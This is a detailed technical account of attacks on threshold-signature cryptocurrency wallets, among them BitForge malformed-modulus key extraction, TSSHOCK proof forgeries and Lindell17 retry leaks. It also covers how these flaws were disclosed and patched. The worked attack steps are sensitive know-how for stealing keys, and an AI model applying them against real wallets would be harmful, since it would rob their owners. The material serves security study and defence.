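A wallet can prevent this attack by locking after an invalid signature, as Lindell wrote. But Makriyannis and colleagues note that an attacker could then lock the wallet indefinitely by changing a single bit of one message. In other threshold protocols, an attacker can block signing only while they keep interfering. A permanent lock is also hard to recover from, because moving the coins to a new wallet takes a signature from the locked key. The owner would need another way to combine the shares, such as a backup.

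They also argue that operators may find it hard to tell an attack from a software bug. Fireblocks' technical report is more optimistic. An invalid signature at the last step should occur only if someone is attacking or the software has a serious bug, so the report recommends recording these events separately from timeouts and other ordinary failures. That seems right, and a company should investigate in either case. But an alert doesn't protect the key if the server keeps signing during the investigation.

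A temporary lock only slows the attack. If the wallet locked for a day after every invalid signature, Alice would need about 100 days to get through 200 sessions. The share doesn't change during the locks, so the bits she has already learned remain useful.

Makriyannis and colleagues recommend instead that Alice prove in zero knowledge that her encrypted partial signature is well formed, and that Bob check the proof before decrypting. He would then reject a Broken Record ciphertext whether the bit it targets is 0 or 1, so Alice would learn nothing from the rejection. A bad message would make only that session fail, and Bob could safely keep signing.

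Adding safeguards changes the protocol, although the flaw is officially in the implementations. Makriyannis and colleagues accept that Lindell's security analysis is sound and that the wallets departed from it, but they think safeguards are better than enforcing the original rule. Every implementation they found got that rule wrong, so it is safer not to depend on it.

Adding the proof would slow signing. Lindell considered adding proofs but rejected them as very slow, and the protocol is so fast because it leaves them out. Someone making a payment from an ordinary wallet would probably barely notice the delay. Lindell cites an optimised version of the older protocol that takes about 400 milliseconds of computation per signature with its full set of proofs, and one extra proof should add less than that. A company that signs in bulk might notice, since Lindell's protocol can produce more than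 100 signatures a second on four cores without the proof.

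## Wallets that accepted malformed Paillier moduli

Unlike BitGo's wallet, many GG18 and GG20 wallets included zero-knowledge proofs, but one dishonest signer could still take the whole key. Their proofs about the Paillier modulus ruled out repeated prime factors but not small ones. In early May 2023, Makriyannis and colleagues discovered that a signer could build a modulus from many small primes, pass every check and recover the other signers' key shares, in some wallets after only sixteen signatures. The flaw, CVE-2023-33241, is usually called BitForge, a name that also covers the retry flaw in Lindell17 wallets.

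### What the proof about the modulus left out

Gennaro and Goldfeder tell honest parties to generate N as the product of two large primes of equal length. But their 2019 text lets a party use "any proof of knowledge of integer factorization" to show the others that N is sound. Such a proof can show that a party knows how to factor N without showing that N has only two prime factors. GG20 is more specific and, according to HashCloak, has each party prove that N is square-free, meaning that no prime divides it twice. The blockchain auditor CertiK describes the same requirement for GG18.

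The usual proof for a Paillier modulus N is the N-th root test, which would have stopped the Zero Proof attack on BitGo. The test rejects N if it has a repeated prime factor, or prime factors p and q where p divides q − 1, but it does not limit how many prime factors N has or how small they are.

Alice, again the attacker, therefore multiplies sixteen different 16-bit primes by one prime of about 1,800 bits to get an N of the usual 2,048 bits. None of the small primes can divide another minus 1, because the larger would then have to be more than twice the smaller, and two 16-bit numbers are never that far apart. Alice also has to make sure that none of the sixteen divides the large prime minus 1, but almost any large prime meets this condition.

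The attacker has to prepare the malformed modulus before the wallet exists, because the parties exchange moduli when they generate the key and use those same moduli for every later signature. Max's *Security Analysis of BitForge Vulnerability in GG18/GG20 Protocol*, written for the wallet company Safeheron, describes an attack on a wallet whose parties are a customer's phone and a company's server. In that case, the attacker needs an imitation of the company's app that can both create a wallet and sign with it.

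### One remainder per signature

If Alice enters a number a in MtA, she decrypts a·x + β modulo N, where x is Bob's key share and β is his mask. To cheat, she enters a = N/p, where p is one of her sixteen small primes.

Suppose x leaves remainder t when divided by p, so that x = m·p + t for some whole number m. Then

(N/p)·x + β = m·N + t·(N/p) + β

The term m·N disappears modulo N, so Alice decrypts t·(N/p) + β. If the mask β is smaller than N/p, dividing by N/p gives her t as the quotient and β as the remainder.

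THORChain, which exchanges coins between blockchains and lost money to a modulus of this kind in May 2026, published a small example. Alice's modulus is N = 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 and Bob's share is x = 23. Over three sessions, Alice enters 105/3 = 35, 105/5 = 21 and 105/7 = 15, and Bob happens to pick the masks 11, 8 and 6.

| Alice's input | Bob's mask | 23 × input + mask | Reply modulo 105 | Alice's division | What she learns |
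|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 11 | 816 | 81 | 2 × 35 + 11 | x mod 3 = 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 491 | 71 | 3 × 21 + 8 | x mod 5 = 3 |
| 15 | 6 | 351 | 36 | 2 × 15 + 6 | x mod 7 = 2 |

After the second session, seven numbers below 105 still fit: 8, 23, 38, 53, 68, 83 and 98. Only 23 also leaves 2 when divided by 7. With the multipliers 70, 21 and 15 that the Chinese remainder theorem gives for these primes, Alice can compute it directly: 70·2 + 21·3 + 15·2 = 233, and subtracting 105 twice leaves 23. (A real wallet would reject 105, because 3 divides 7 − 1, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.)

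The method depends on each mask being smaller than the input next to it, as it is in the table. If Bob had picked 46 as his first mask, the total would have been 851, which is 11 modulo 105. Alice would have divided 11 by 35, got 0, and wrongly concluded that 3 divides x. At full size, the condition holds easily in a wallet that uses the smaller mask from the 2021 revision, because N/p has about 2,032 bits and the mask about 1,280.

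Alice learns one remainder per session, so she needs sixteen sessions to recover a 256-bit share. Makriyannis and colleagues call the attack 6ix1een. If there are more signers, she sends the same kind of input to all of them and learns a remainder of every share in each session, so she still needs only sixteen sessions.

Alice can also hide the attack. As in Zero Proof, Bob's replies involve both his key share and his share of a random number, and she can read a remainder of each. She then subtracts t·(N/p) from each reply, which leaves only the mask, the same value an honest signer would have received after entering 0. Alice finishes the session as if her input had been 0, and the signature is valid.

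The leak happens in the first round, before Alice has to use her own key share. According to Fireblocks' *Vulnerability Report*, which the company sent privately to vendors, someone who can intercept and change the messages between the parties may be able to carry out the attack without controlling a signer.

### Forging the range proof

Bob should reject N/p as an input, because the range proof is meant to show that Alice's number has at most about 768 bits, and N/p is far larger. But the small factors of N also let her forge this proof.

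Alice answers the challenge e with z = u + e·a, where u is a random number she has already sent encrypted. Bob raises her encryption of a to the power e, multiplies the result by her encryption of u, and checks that the product is an encryption of z. He also checks that z is small.

If e is a multiple of p, then e·(N/p) is 0 modulo N, so raising Alice's ciphertext to the power e gives an encryption of 0. She answers with z = u, which is small enough, and Bob's equation holds. For example, with N = 105, p = 3 and an input of 35, she passes on a challenge of 6 because 6 × 35 = 210, which is twice 105. She fails on a challenge of 7 because 7 × 35 = 245, which leaves a remainder of 35.

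Alice must also compute a value from *a* and Bob's auxiliary parameters, and there she uses 0 instead of N/p. The two halves of the proof are now about different values, but Bob's checks don't detect the mismatch for this challenge.

Only about one challenge in 65,000 is a multiple of a 16-bit prime. If Bob chose the challenge, Alice would fail almost every time and he would notice. But the wallets use the Fiat-Shamir transformation, so the challenge is a hash that she computes on her own machine. She can keep changing u until the hash is a multiple of p, and Bob sees only the successful attempt. Makriyannis and colleagues calculate that if she can try up to 2³² values, her chance of finding nothing is below 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. This search would not work with an honest modulus, because its prime factors have about 1,024 bits and the challenge has at most 256, so only a challenge of 0 could be a multiple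 of either factor.

Alice takes one prime at a time to keep this search short. She could enter N divided by two of her primes and learn both remainders in one session, but she would need a challenge that is a multiple of both primes, which takes about four billion attempts to find. Each further prime would make the search 65,000 times longer. Zero Proof could extract everything at once because BitGo's wallet had no range proof to forge.

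### The size of the mask

Alice can read the remainders only if Bob's mask is smaller than her input, and GG18 and GG20 have specified two different sizes for the mask. The original mask could be any number up to N, which hides x perfectly even when Alice's input is malformed. In the small example with input 35, the masks 11, 46 and 81 give the replies 81, 11 and 46, from which Alice would read remainders of 2, 0 and 1. Bob is equally likely to pick any of these masks, so she learns nothing about x from the reply.

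The 2021 revision shrank the mask for an unrelated reason, which was to stop a malicious Bob from using an oversized mask to cause the leak about the random numbers behind a signature. The revised protocol has him prove that his mask is far below N, as HashCloak's summary of GG20 explains. This works only if honest parties choose small masks too. The masks now go up to q⁵, or about 1,280 bits, where q is the 256-bit number in the signature formula.

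Fireblocks said in *Vulnerabilities discovered and patched in legacy MPC algorithm* that its researchers had not shown this leak to be exploitable. The smaller mask that closed the leak is safe if N is well formed and the range proof is sound. But in wallets that accepted malformed moduli, it allowed an attacker to steal the key in sixteen signatures.

With the old mask, Alice enters N/p with a forged range proof as before, but she has to guess the remainder t. She then subtracts t·(N/p) from Bob's reply. If her guess is right, only the mask is left and she can finish the session as if she had entered 0; otherwise, the signature is invalid. In the small example with a mask of 46, Bob's reply is 11. If she guesses 2, she subtracts 70 and gets −59, which is 46 modulo 105, the correct mask. If she guesses 1, she subtracts 35 and gets 81 modulo 105, and the signature fails.

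Since Bob multiplies her input by two secrets, she has to guess two remainders correctly in the same session, which has a 1 in p² chance. She learns nothing from a failure, because she can't know which guess was wrong and Bob uses a new random number next time. In the Lindell17 attack, by contrast, each failed signature revealed a bit.

A single 16-bit prime would now take billions of attempts, so Makriyannis and colleagues use the 39 primes from 3 to 173 instead. Together these give about 226 bits of the share, and the attacker finds the rest by brute force. They calculate a 44 percent chance of success after 1.4 million signatures and call the attack Death by 1M Cuts. Their calculation allows a fixed number of attempts for each prime. An attacker who moves on as soon as a guess succeeds would need only about 350,000 attempts on average, the sum of the squares of the 39 primes.

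But their list contains pairs such as 3 and 7, which the square-free proof would reject. To pass the proof, Alice could use the 29 primes from 167 to 331, which contain no such pairs. They give slightly more bits and take about 1.8 million attempts on average, so a million is still a fair estimate of the scale. She also has to attack each honest party separately, which doubles the number of signatures if there are two.

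At one attempt per second, a million signatures take about twelve days, and all but a few dozen of them fail. A wallet would be safe if it stopped signing after repeated failures or if its operator investigated them. Some wallets also tested N for very small factors. According to Fireblocks, a check for factors below 2¹² raises the number of signatures needed to as many as a billion, though the company's private report in May had put the figure at only 10 million. The check does not stop the sixteen-signature attack, which uses primes well above 2¹².

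Apache Milagro, an open-source cryptography project, used a mask of only 256 bits, which neither version of the protocol allows. Fireblocks found that a party could follow the protocol and still recover the key from the record of a signing session, so Milagro's wallet code was insecure even against a semi-honest adversary. The product of two 256-bit secrets has up to 512 bits, so a 256-bit mask covers only the lower half. A signer can divide the decrypted number by their own input to get Bob's share plus a small error, then correct the error by testing nearby numbers against Bob's public point.

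| Mask | Where | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | Apache Milagro | The record of an ordinary signing session |
| About 1,280 bits | GG18 and GG20 as revised in 2021 | 16 signatures, which can all be valid |
| About 2,048 bits | Original GG18 and GG20, and most libraries in 2023 | About a million signatures per honest party, nearly all invalid |

### Pi-mod and Pi-fac

A larger mask slows the attack but does not remove its cause. To remove the cause, the parties have to prove more about their moduli. Fireblocks recommended two proofs from CGGMP21: Pi-mod, which shows that N is the product of exactly two primes, and Pi-fac, which shows that N has no small factor.

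Pi-mod relies on how many numbers are squares modulo the prime factors of N. Half of the nonzero numbers modulo a prime are squares. If N has two prime factors, a number can be a square modulo both, only the first, only the second, or neither. The owner must choose primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so that −1 is a square modulo neither. The owner also publishes a number w that is a square modulo just one of them. For any number y, exactly one of y, −y, w·y and −w·y is then a square modulo both primes, and the owner can compute a root of it to answer the challenge y.

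If N has three prime factors, there are eight types of number, and multiplying by 1, −1, w or −w can bring at most half of them to the right type, so the owner of N fails at least half of the challenges. Alice's modulus has seventeen prime factors, which give 131,072 types, so she could answer only about one challenge in 33,000. Pi-mod also repeats the test with N-th roots, which rules out repeated primes.

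THORChain's patched software derives 80 challenges by hashing N, w and other data. Alice can try different values of w on her own machine, as she does with u when she forges the range proof. But for any N with more than two prime factors, each w has at most a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance of working. THORChain estimates that the search would take about 38,000 years at a trillion attempts per second.

Pi-fac shows that the owner knows two factors of N and that neither is too large. The owner commits to the factors P and Q without revealing them, receives a challenge e, and answers with e·P and e·Q, each with a random number added to hide it. The verifier checks that the answers fit the commitments, that P times Q is N, and that both answers are below a limit. Since the product is fixed, limiting how large both factors can be also limits how small they can be. Alice's large prime has about 1,800 bits, so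 the answer for whichever factor is divisible by it will exceed the limit.

Because of the random numbers, the proof bounds the size of the factors only loosely. Honestly generated factors have about 1,024 bits, but the proof guarantees only that both are greater than 2²⁵⁶. That is enough to protect the range proof, because Alice can forge that proof only when the challenge is a multiple of a factor of N, and a nonzero 256-bit challenge is too small to be a multiple of either factor.

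A wallet needs both proofs. If it checked only Pi-mod, Alice could multiply a 16-bit prime by a 2,032-bit prime, forge range proofs for the small prime and learn the remainder of Bob's share modulo that prime. This would give her only 16 bits, but an attacker who controlled several signers could use a different small prime for each and combine the remainders.

Pi-fac alone would not hinder Alice, because it doesn't test whether the two factors are prime. THORChain gives the example of 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 1,155, which the owner can present as 33 × 35, two factors of nearly equal size. At full size, Alice could multiply 128 different 16-bit primes and split them into two groups of 64, each with a product of about 1,024 bits, the size of a prime in a properly generated modulus. She could then carry out the sixteen-signature attack exactly as before.

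Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, added both proofs to tss-lib, its open-source signing library. According to the advisory reproduced in Averlon's *GHSA-h24c-6p6p-m3vx*, the proofs cover both the Paillier modulus and the second modulus in each party's auxiliary parameters. Binance also extended the procedure for replacing key shares with a round in which the parties confirm that they have all received valid proofs.

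The parties run these proofs when they generate keys, so signing doesn't become slower. In *Two-Round 2PC ECDSA at the Cost of 1 OLE*, Adjedj, Blokh and colleagues (2024) include both proofs in a newer two-party protocol that needs about 50 milliseconds of computation per signature. They point out that a company with many customers generates keys all the time, so efficient wallet setup still matters.

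### Telling more than ten vendors at once

Fireblocks had confirmed the flaw by 5 May 2023. It then had to privately warn everyone who used the protocols, but it didn't know who they all were. Makriyannis and colleagues started from a list of open-source libraries that Zengo maintained and looked on GitHub for companies that had copied the code. They also searched the web for firms that mentioned MPC, GG18 or GG20 in their marketing. They kept a spreadsheet of companies that might be affected, wrote to their security chiefs, and tried LinkedIn or mutual contacts when nobody answered. Some companies didn't understand at first how serious the problem was. Every company had 90 days to fix the flaw, and none asked for more time.

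The flaw affected more than ten vendors and libraries. Fireblocks named Binance's custody service and five open-source projects: Binance's tss-lib, Safeheron's C++ library, Zengo's multi-party-ecdsa, Apache Milagro and BitGoJS. Safeheron and Milagro confirmed their patches. Nobody was actively maintaining the GG18 and GG20 code in Zengo's library, and it remained unpatched. Fireblocks warned that other products were probably vulnerable too, because the protocols were popular.

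The researchers demonstrated the sixteen-signature attack on Safeheron's open-source library. They did not try it on a company's live servers, although they had done so with BitGo and Zengo. Fireblocks published its findings, with code for the attack, on 9 August 2023.

A wallet company could also find out whether anyone had already used the flaw, even if every signature had been valid, because the attacker has to give the other signers a malformed modulus and they keep a copy. In its private report, Fireblocks told vendors to try to factor every Paillier modulus they had stored, including ones since replaced. Specialised algorithms find factors of up to about 80 bits fairly easily, and an honest modulus never has one that small. Fireblocks advised any vendor that found such a factor to conclude that someone had exploited the flaw. Safeheron released a tool for testing moduli in batches.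 BitGo's customers could have used the same test to check for Zero Proof, whose prime pairs are just as small.

### Specification or code

Fireblocks placed the flaw in the specification of GG18 and GG20, "at the pseudocode level", and advised every vendor that had implemented the papers to assume it was vulnerable. Fireblocks had an interest in this conclusion because it sells wallets based on its own protocol, MPC-CMP, a forerunner of CGGMP21. It had also been urging the industry to abandon GG18 since the earlier leak. But companies with the opposite interest reached the same conclusion. Binance opens its advisory for tss-lib, also carried in Miggo's *GHSA-h24c-6p6p-m3vx*, by saying that the GG18 specification contains the vulnerability. A library's owner might naturally blame the paper, but Safeheron's experience supports the claim.

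According to Max, the open-source version of Safeheron's software followed the papers strictly and was vulnerable. The commercial version added the modulus proofs from CMP20 and CGGMP21, which the papers did not require, and was safe. NVD's *CVE-2023-33241 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, likewise warns about wallets that implement GG18 or GG20 in general and doesn't name a faulty product.

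The failure to check for small factors was a flaw in the specification. The papers tell each party to use two large primes, which rules out a modulus with seventeen prime factors, but the protocols are supposed to be secure against malicious parties who break the rules. Neither a proof of knowledge nor a proof that N is square-free enforces this one. An auditor who compared the code with the paper line by line could easily have missed the flaw. HashCloak's notes for GG20 implementers warn that N must not be too short and list the proof that it is square-free, but they don't mention small factors.

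Milagro's mask and BitGo's decision to leave out the proofs were implementation errors. The libraries of Binance, Zengo and the Dutch bank ING also departed from the current papers by keeping the old mask, but this happened to make their keys harder to steal. An attacker needed about a million signatures to steal a key from one of these libraries, but as few as sixteen if a library carefully followed the 2021 revision.

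## Forged discrete-logarithm proofs: the TSSHOCK attacks

Alice attacked those wallets through her Paillier modulus. She also gives the other parties a second modulus, Ñ, and two bases, h₁ and h₂, which they use to build the range proofs they send her. The security company Verichains (2023) found nine implementations in which she could publish false bases, forge the proof that the bases were sound, and read the other parties' secrets from their range proofs. It calls its three attacks TSSHOCK.

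### What false bases give away

Bob's range proof for a secret x includes the number

h₁ˣ · h₂ᵗ mod Ñ

in which the random t is meant to hide x from Alice. If h₁ is a power of h₂, say h₁ = h₂ʷ, this is h₂ raised to the power w·x + t. Bob picks t from a range far larger than the number of different powers of h₂, so he is about equally likely to land on any of them whatever x is. Alice learns nothing.

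If h₁ is not a power of h₂, the random t no longer hides all of x. Take Ñ = 77 and h₁ = 2, whose powers modulo 77 repeat after 30 steps. Alice publishes h₂ = 2⁵ = 32, whose powers repeat after six steps (32, 23, 43, 67, 65, 1) and do not include 2. Suppose Bob's secret x is 13 and he picks t = 4. He sends 2¹³ · 32⁴, which is 8 modulo 77. Alice raises this to the sixth power and gets 36. The sixth power turns 32ᵗ into 1 for any t, so 36 must equal 64ˣ. The powers of 64 repeat after five steps (64, 15, 36, 71, 1), and 36 is the third, so Alice learns that x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

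In general, Alice picks a number d that divides the number of steps after which the powers of h₁ repeat, sets h₂ = h₁ᵈ, and learns x modulo d. If d is larger than the 256-bit q of the signature formula, she learns all of x. The largest possible d makes h₂ equal to 1, and then Bob's number is h₁ˣ.

Alice also has to solve a discrete logarithm, which she makes easy by choosing a suitable Ñ. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the square of a prime p, because (1 + p)ˣ is 1 + x·p modulo p², and she can get x from that by subtracting 1 and dividing by p. Alternatively, she could give Ñ a prime factor of only 256 bits and solve the logarithm modulo that prime.

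The attacker can compute the private key once she has every party's share of any one of three values: the key, κ (the inverse of the nonce) or γ (the random number that masks κ). The parties use all these shares as inputs to MtA when producing a single signature, with range proofs built on her bases.

### The 2020 attack with a base of 1

At first, Alice didn't have to forge a proof. *Attacking Threshold Wallets* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2021) describes a library that mixed up two sound designs. In one, a trusted outsider generates Ñ, h₁ and h₂, so the parties needn't check them. In the other, the verifier of the range proofs generates these numbers and proves that they are sound. The library let the verifier generate the numbers but didn't have anyone check them.

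Their attack, Golden Shoe, sets h₂ to 1. The dishonest party must take part in key generation and in one signature, which is still valid. They give two ways to recover x from h₁ˣ. The first uses h₁ = 2 and an Ñ so large that 2ˣ is never reduced modulo Ñ. This can't work for a real key share, because if x has 256 bits, 2ˣ can have about 2²⁵⁶ bits, too many for any computer to store. The second uses an Ñ that is a product of small primes, and it is practical.

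Aumasson and Shlomovits had already presented their findings at the Black Hat USA security conference in 2020. Taurus' *Attacking threshold wallets* (2020), a notice from the custody company that Aumasson co-founded, drew attention to their paper in late September of that year. Binance's tss-lib had the same flaw. mpcsec's *Common Multi-Party Computation Pitfalls* shows that during key generation its code saved whatever three numbers arrived. (The guide's contributors come from zkSecurity, Trail of Bits, Partisia and Zama, as zkSecurity's *mpcsec.org* (2026) explains.)

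Aumasson and Shlomovits also found a way to lock a wallet, which they call Forget-and-Forgive. The parties periodically replace their key shares, and each party overwrites its old share only if the data it receives is valid. An attacker sends valid data to some parties and invalid data to the rest, so some hold new shares while others keep their old ones. If neither group has enough matching shares to sign, the money is stuck, and the attacker may be able to demand a ransom.

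The library's developers added a final round in which the parties confirm success before saving anything. But an attacker can also send different confirmations to different parties. According to mpcsec, Kudelski Security warned in an audit of ING's library that the extra round "might actually make things worse" unless every party is certain to receive the same message.

### Proving that one base is a power of the other

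Binance repaired the Golden Shoe flaw by making each party prove that h₁ is a power of h₂, and also that h₂ is a power of h₁. The proof resembles Schnorr's, but its challenge is a single bit. To show that she knows a w with h₁ = h₂ʷ:

1. Alice picks a random u and sends the commitment A = h₂ᵘ mod Ñ.
2. Bob sends back a challenge c, which is 0 or 1.
3. Alice answers with z = u + c·w.
4. Bob accepts if h₂ᶻ equals A·h₁ᶜ modulo Ñ.

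If no such w exists, Alice can still prepare for one of the two challenges. For c = 0 she follows the protocol and answers u. For c = 1 she picks z first and sends A = h₂ᶻ/h₁. She can't do both with the same A, so she has an even chance of getting caught.

The parties therefore repeat the proof. CGGMP21 recommends at least 80 repetitions, and tss-lib uses 128. A cheater who has to guess 128 bits succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Trail of Bits' *Specialized Zero-Knowledge Proof failures* compares this to winning the Powerball jackpot four times in a row.

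The wallets use the Fiat-Shamir transformation here too, so Alice sends all 128 commitments at once and takes the challenge bits from a hash of Ñ, h₁, h₂ and the commitments. As with her forged range proofs, she can retry as often as she likes. Guessing all 128 bits would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts per second, but each TSSHOCK attack makes the forgery far easier.

### Alpha-shuffle: rearranging the commitments

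To hash a list of numbers, a program first has to turn it into one string of bytes. tss-lib wrote the numbers one after another, with a dollar sign after each. But a number's bytes can also include a dollar sign. Kudelski Security's *Multiple CVEs in threshold cryptography implementations* (2023) gives the example of the lists ["a$", "b"] and ["a", "$b"], which both turn into a$$b$ and so have the same hash.

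Alpha-shuffle gets its name from α, the paper's symbol for the commitment. Suppose Alice has a commitment A = h₂ᶻ that is the single byte 7. She makes a second commitment, B, from the three bytes 7, $ and 7. (The dollar sign is byte 36, so B as a single number is 467,975.) She then sets h₁ to A/B modulo Ñ, so that B·h₁ = A = h₂ᶻ modulo Ñ. The same answer z now passes with commitment A if the challenge bit is 0 and with B if it is 1.

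Alice doesn't know the bits when she computes the hash. With four repetitions, she might guess that two bits will be 1 and hash the list A, A, B, B, which is encoded as 7$7$7$7$7$7$. If the hash produces the bits 1, 0, 0, 1, she reorders the list to B, A, A, B so that every commitment matches its bit. The reordered list has the same encoding, so the hash and the bits stay the same.

She has to guess only how many bits are 1, not which ones. With 80 repetitions there are 81 possible counts, and Nguyen and colleagues calculate that trying them all succeeds 64 percent of the time. If none works, she starts again with another A. More repetitions barely reduce her chance of success, which is still about 64 percent with 128.

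In the simplest version of the attack, Alice sets h₂ to 1. Nguyen and colleagues describe a way around each check they encountered. If a library rejects 1, Alice can use Ñ − 1, which is −1 modulo Ñ, and square Bob's number to remove the sign. If the library also requires a proof that h₂ is a power of h₁, she can pick an h₁ that makes this true and prove it honestly.

Trail of Bits found that tss-lib accepted bases and commitments of 0, which pass because they make both sides of Bob's equation 0. The bug would not reveal Bob's secret, because his own number would also be 0, but it could let an attacker block transactions. (A degenerate range proof later played a part in the THORChain theft of 2026.) Binance added checks that reject 0 and 1, but the code reproduced by mpcsec still accepts Ñ − 1.

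Taurus' own library, multi-party-sig, was also vulnerable to alpha-shuffle, although it implements CGGMP21, the protocol that Fireblocks recommended as a replacement for GG18. In CGGMP21, the parties commit to Ñ, h₁ and h₂ before they learn another value that goes into the hash. Alice therefore gets only one set of guesses, with a 64 percent chance of success. If she fails, key generation has to abort and the others might identify her.

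However, a library is likely to use the same ambiguous hash for the commitment to the bases. Alice can then prepare a harmless pair of bases with the same hash. If the forgery fails, she reveals that pair and behaves honestly until the parties next generate or replace their shares, when she can try again. On average she needs 1.55 attempts.

Kudelski Security had reported the ambiguity to Binance four years earlier. Kudelski's *tss-lib Security Audit* (2019) rated it low in severity and stated that none of the audit's findings could by itself break the scheme or reveal secrets. The audit gave the example of a one-entry list with the same hash as a two-entry list, and suggested recording the length of each entry. The code that Verichains attacked recorded only the number of entries. This distinguishes the two lists in the audit's example, but it doesn't distinguish Alice's shuffled list from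 the original, because both have the same number of entries.

In 2022, Kudelski Security found the flaw again in io.finnet's version of tss-lib. The company added an eight-byte length to every entry, and Binance adopted the fix.

### C-split: one big challenge in place of many small ones

Running a proof 128 times is slow. Schnorr's proof needs only one run because its challenge has 256 bits, and the libraries of Axelar, ING and Zengo also used a single large challenge for the bases. A prover who can answer two challenges, c and c′, for the same commitment knows (c − c′)·w and can find w by dividing by c − c′. This always works in Schnorr's proof because the division is modulo a prime. For the bases, the division can fail because the powers of h₂ modulo Ñ repeat after a number of steps that is not prime. A cheating prover may then be able to answer many challenges even though no w exists.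 With one-bit challenges, the division always works because two different challenges can only differ by 1.

Alice can cheat in the earlier example, where Ñ = 77, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 32. No power of 32 equals 2 modulo 77, but if the challenge is 10, she can answer z = u + 2, because 32² = 2¹⁰. The same trick works for any multiple of 5, so she changes u until the hash is one, which takes five attempts on average. If she had used h₂ = h₁², any even challenge would work, and the 256-bit challenge would give Bob only one bit of protection.

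At full size, Alice sets h₂ = h₁ᵈ with a d of, say, 32 bits and needs about four billion attempts. This gives her each of Bob's secrets modulo d, or only 32 bits of each. Further signatures don't give her new remainders of his key share, since d stays the same. She uses the signature formula instead. Multiplying it by γ gives

s·γ = δ·(H(m) + r·x) mod q

where x now stands for the whole private key and δ = κ·γ is public. The only unknowns are γ and x, and she knows the remainder of each modulo d, which leaves about 224 unknown bits in each. A second signature adds another 256-bit equation but only one new unknown, because γ changes and the key does not. Each signature therefore narrows down the key by up to 32 bits.

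Alice can then solve these equations with a lattice method, a standard way of finding small whole-number solutions. Nguyen and colleagues simulated groups of 32 signers, where the attacker gains about 25 bits per signature. About 2²⁰² possibilities remained after one signature and about 2²⁸ after eight, which is easy to search. With a 56-bit d, Alice needs only two signatures, but she must attempt the forgery about 2⁵⁶ times and then run a search of about 2⁵³ steps. A patient attacker would presumably choose the smaller d and wait for more signatures.

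If a library leaves out the range proof that the second party in MtA should send, Alice sees only proofs about shares of κ. Zengo's library apparently left it out, and Nguyen and colleagues say an attack on it takes two dishonest signers and one signature. The two signers use different values of d and combine their remainders with the Chinese remainder theorem. If each d has 64 bits, they learn half of κ and need about 2⁶⁴ steps to find the rest. Nguyen and colleagues consider this possible but computationally demanding, and think an attack with three dishonest signers is more practical.

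### C-guess: 128 repetitions cut to one

Multichain, a blockchain bridge, kept the one-bit challenge but cut the repetitions in its version of tss-lib from 128 to 1. This raised a cheater's chance of forging a proof from 2⁻¹²⁸ to 1/2 per attempt. Alice guesses the bit, prepares a commitment for it and computes the hash to check her guess. If she guessed wrong, she tries again, so a forged proof takes two attempts on average. She broadcasts her false bases during key generation and recovers the key from the first signature.

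Multichain gained little from this change. The parties exchange these proofs only when they generate or replace key shares, so removing 127 repetitions did not speed up signing.

### Which libraries fell, and who would notice

Nguyen and colleagues calculated what an attacker needs, assuming one who can carry out about 2⁶⁴ steps of computation.

| Attack | Libraries | Dishonest parties | Signatures |
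|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-shuffle | Binance's tss-lib; the versions of it used by Multichain, Swingby, THORChain and Threshold Network; Taurus' multi-party-sig | 1 | 1 |
| C-split | Axelar's tofn, ING's threshold-signatures | 1 | 2 |
| C-split | Zengo's multi-party-ecdsa | 2 | 1 |
| C-guess | Multichain | 1 | 1 |

Verichains says the attacks leave no trace, which is true during signing. Alice breaks the protocol only when the parties set up their shares. After that, she follows it and reads what the others send her, so no signatures fail, whereas the attack on Lindell17 wallets causes failed signatures.

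But the other parties have received her bases, and tss-lib saves them. In the simplest form of alpha-shuffle, h₂ is 1 or Ñ − 1, which anyone who checked would recognise. The forged proof also repeats only two different commitments, while an honest one should contain 128. C-split is much harder to detect. Nguyen and colleagues found its bases and proof statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. An Ñ that is a perfect square would expose Alice, but one with a single 256-bit prime factor probably would not.

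Verichains claims that attackers could have stolen "potentially millions to billions of dollars". Its most specific figure is for THORChain, whose vaults it says held $180 million when Verichains handed over a working exploit in March 2023. THORChain halted its network on 28 March. Verichains says that more than two months later THORChain refused to pay a reward, on the grounds that the attack relied on a known hash collision. Verichains asks why, in that case, THORChain had kept running the vulnerable code.

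The broader claim is harder to assess because Verichains demonstrated its thefts in development environments and on private test networks. Two of the nine libraries may also have protected no money, since Axelar told Verichains that its network did not use threshold ECDSA, and Zengo said it did not use the affected code in production.

### What a challenge has to include

Two other hashing errors in tss-lib weakened different proofs. In MtA, Bob has to prove that the b he used satisfies X = b·G, where X is his public point. Part of this proof works like Schnorr's, so Bob must fix his commitment A before he learns the challenge. Until September 2019, tss-lib left A out of the hash that produces the challenge. Bob could therefore compute the challenge first and then choose an A that passed, even if his b did not match X.

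The 2019 audit rated this error medium severity and said it did not allow a valid proof for different data. That seems too generous, because Bob can find such an A for any X. The damage is probably limited to signing, where he could make signatures fail without the others knowing whom to blame.

The second error, CVE-2022-47930, concerns the Schnorr proof that each party uses to show it knows its key share. The challenge was a hash of G, the public point and the commitment, with nothing to identify the prover or the session. mpcsec describes a party that waits for Bob's public point and proof and then submits both as its own. The copied proof passes although the copier doesn't know the secret, and the copier could also reuse it in a later session.

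Copying means the other parties can no longer be sure that everyone knows their own share, though it does not reveal Bob's secret. Kudelski Security found the same omission in several other proofs in io.finnet's version. A similar copying flaw in FRESCO, a general-purpose MPC framework, shows that commitments need the same protection.

A session identifier helps only if it differs between sessions. When BitGo converted its older wallets to the DKLS protocol, its code set the identifier to 32 zero bytes for every wallet. The parties all used the same value, so no check failed. BitGo now derives the identifier from each wallet's public key and another wallet-specific value. tss-lib's instructions call for a session identifier with every message but don't specify how to create one, so two teams can easily build wallets that reject each other's proofs.

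mpcsec's rule is to hash every value that appears in the verifier's equation, along with the prover's identity, the session and the type of proof. Nguyen and colleagues add a test for the encoding: if a program could not turn the bytes back into exactly the original list, the encoding is wrong. Recording the length of every entry is enough to pass this test.

Even a perfect hash would not have stopped c-split or c-guess, because a cheating prover had too high a chance of success on each attempt in those libraries. A developer who changes the number of repetitions or the size of the challenge has to recalculate that chance.

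The whole group also has to update together when the hash is corrected. Each party recomputes the others' challenges, so a wallet with the new encoding rejects proofs from one that still uses the old encoding.

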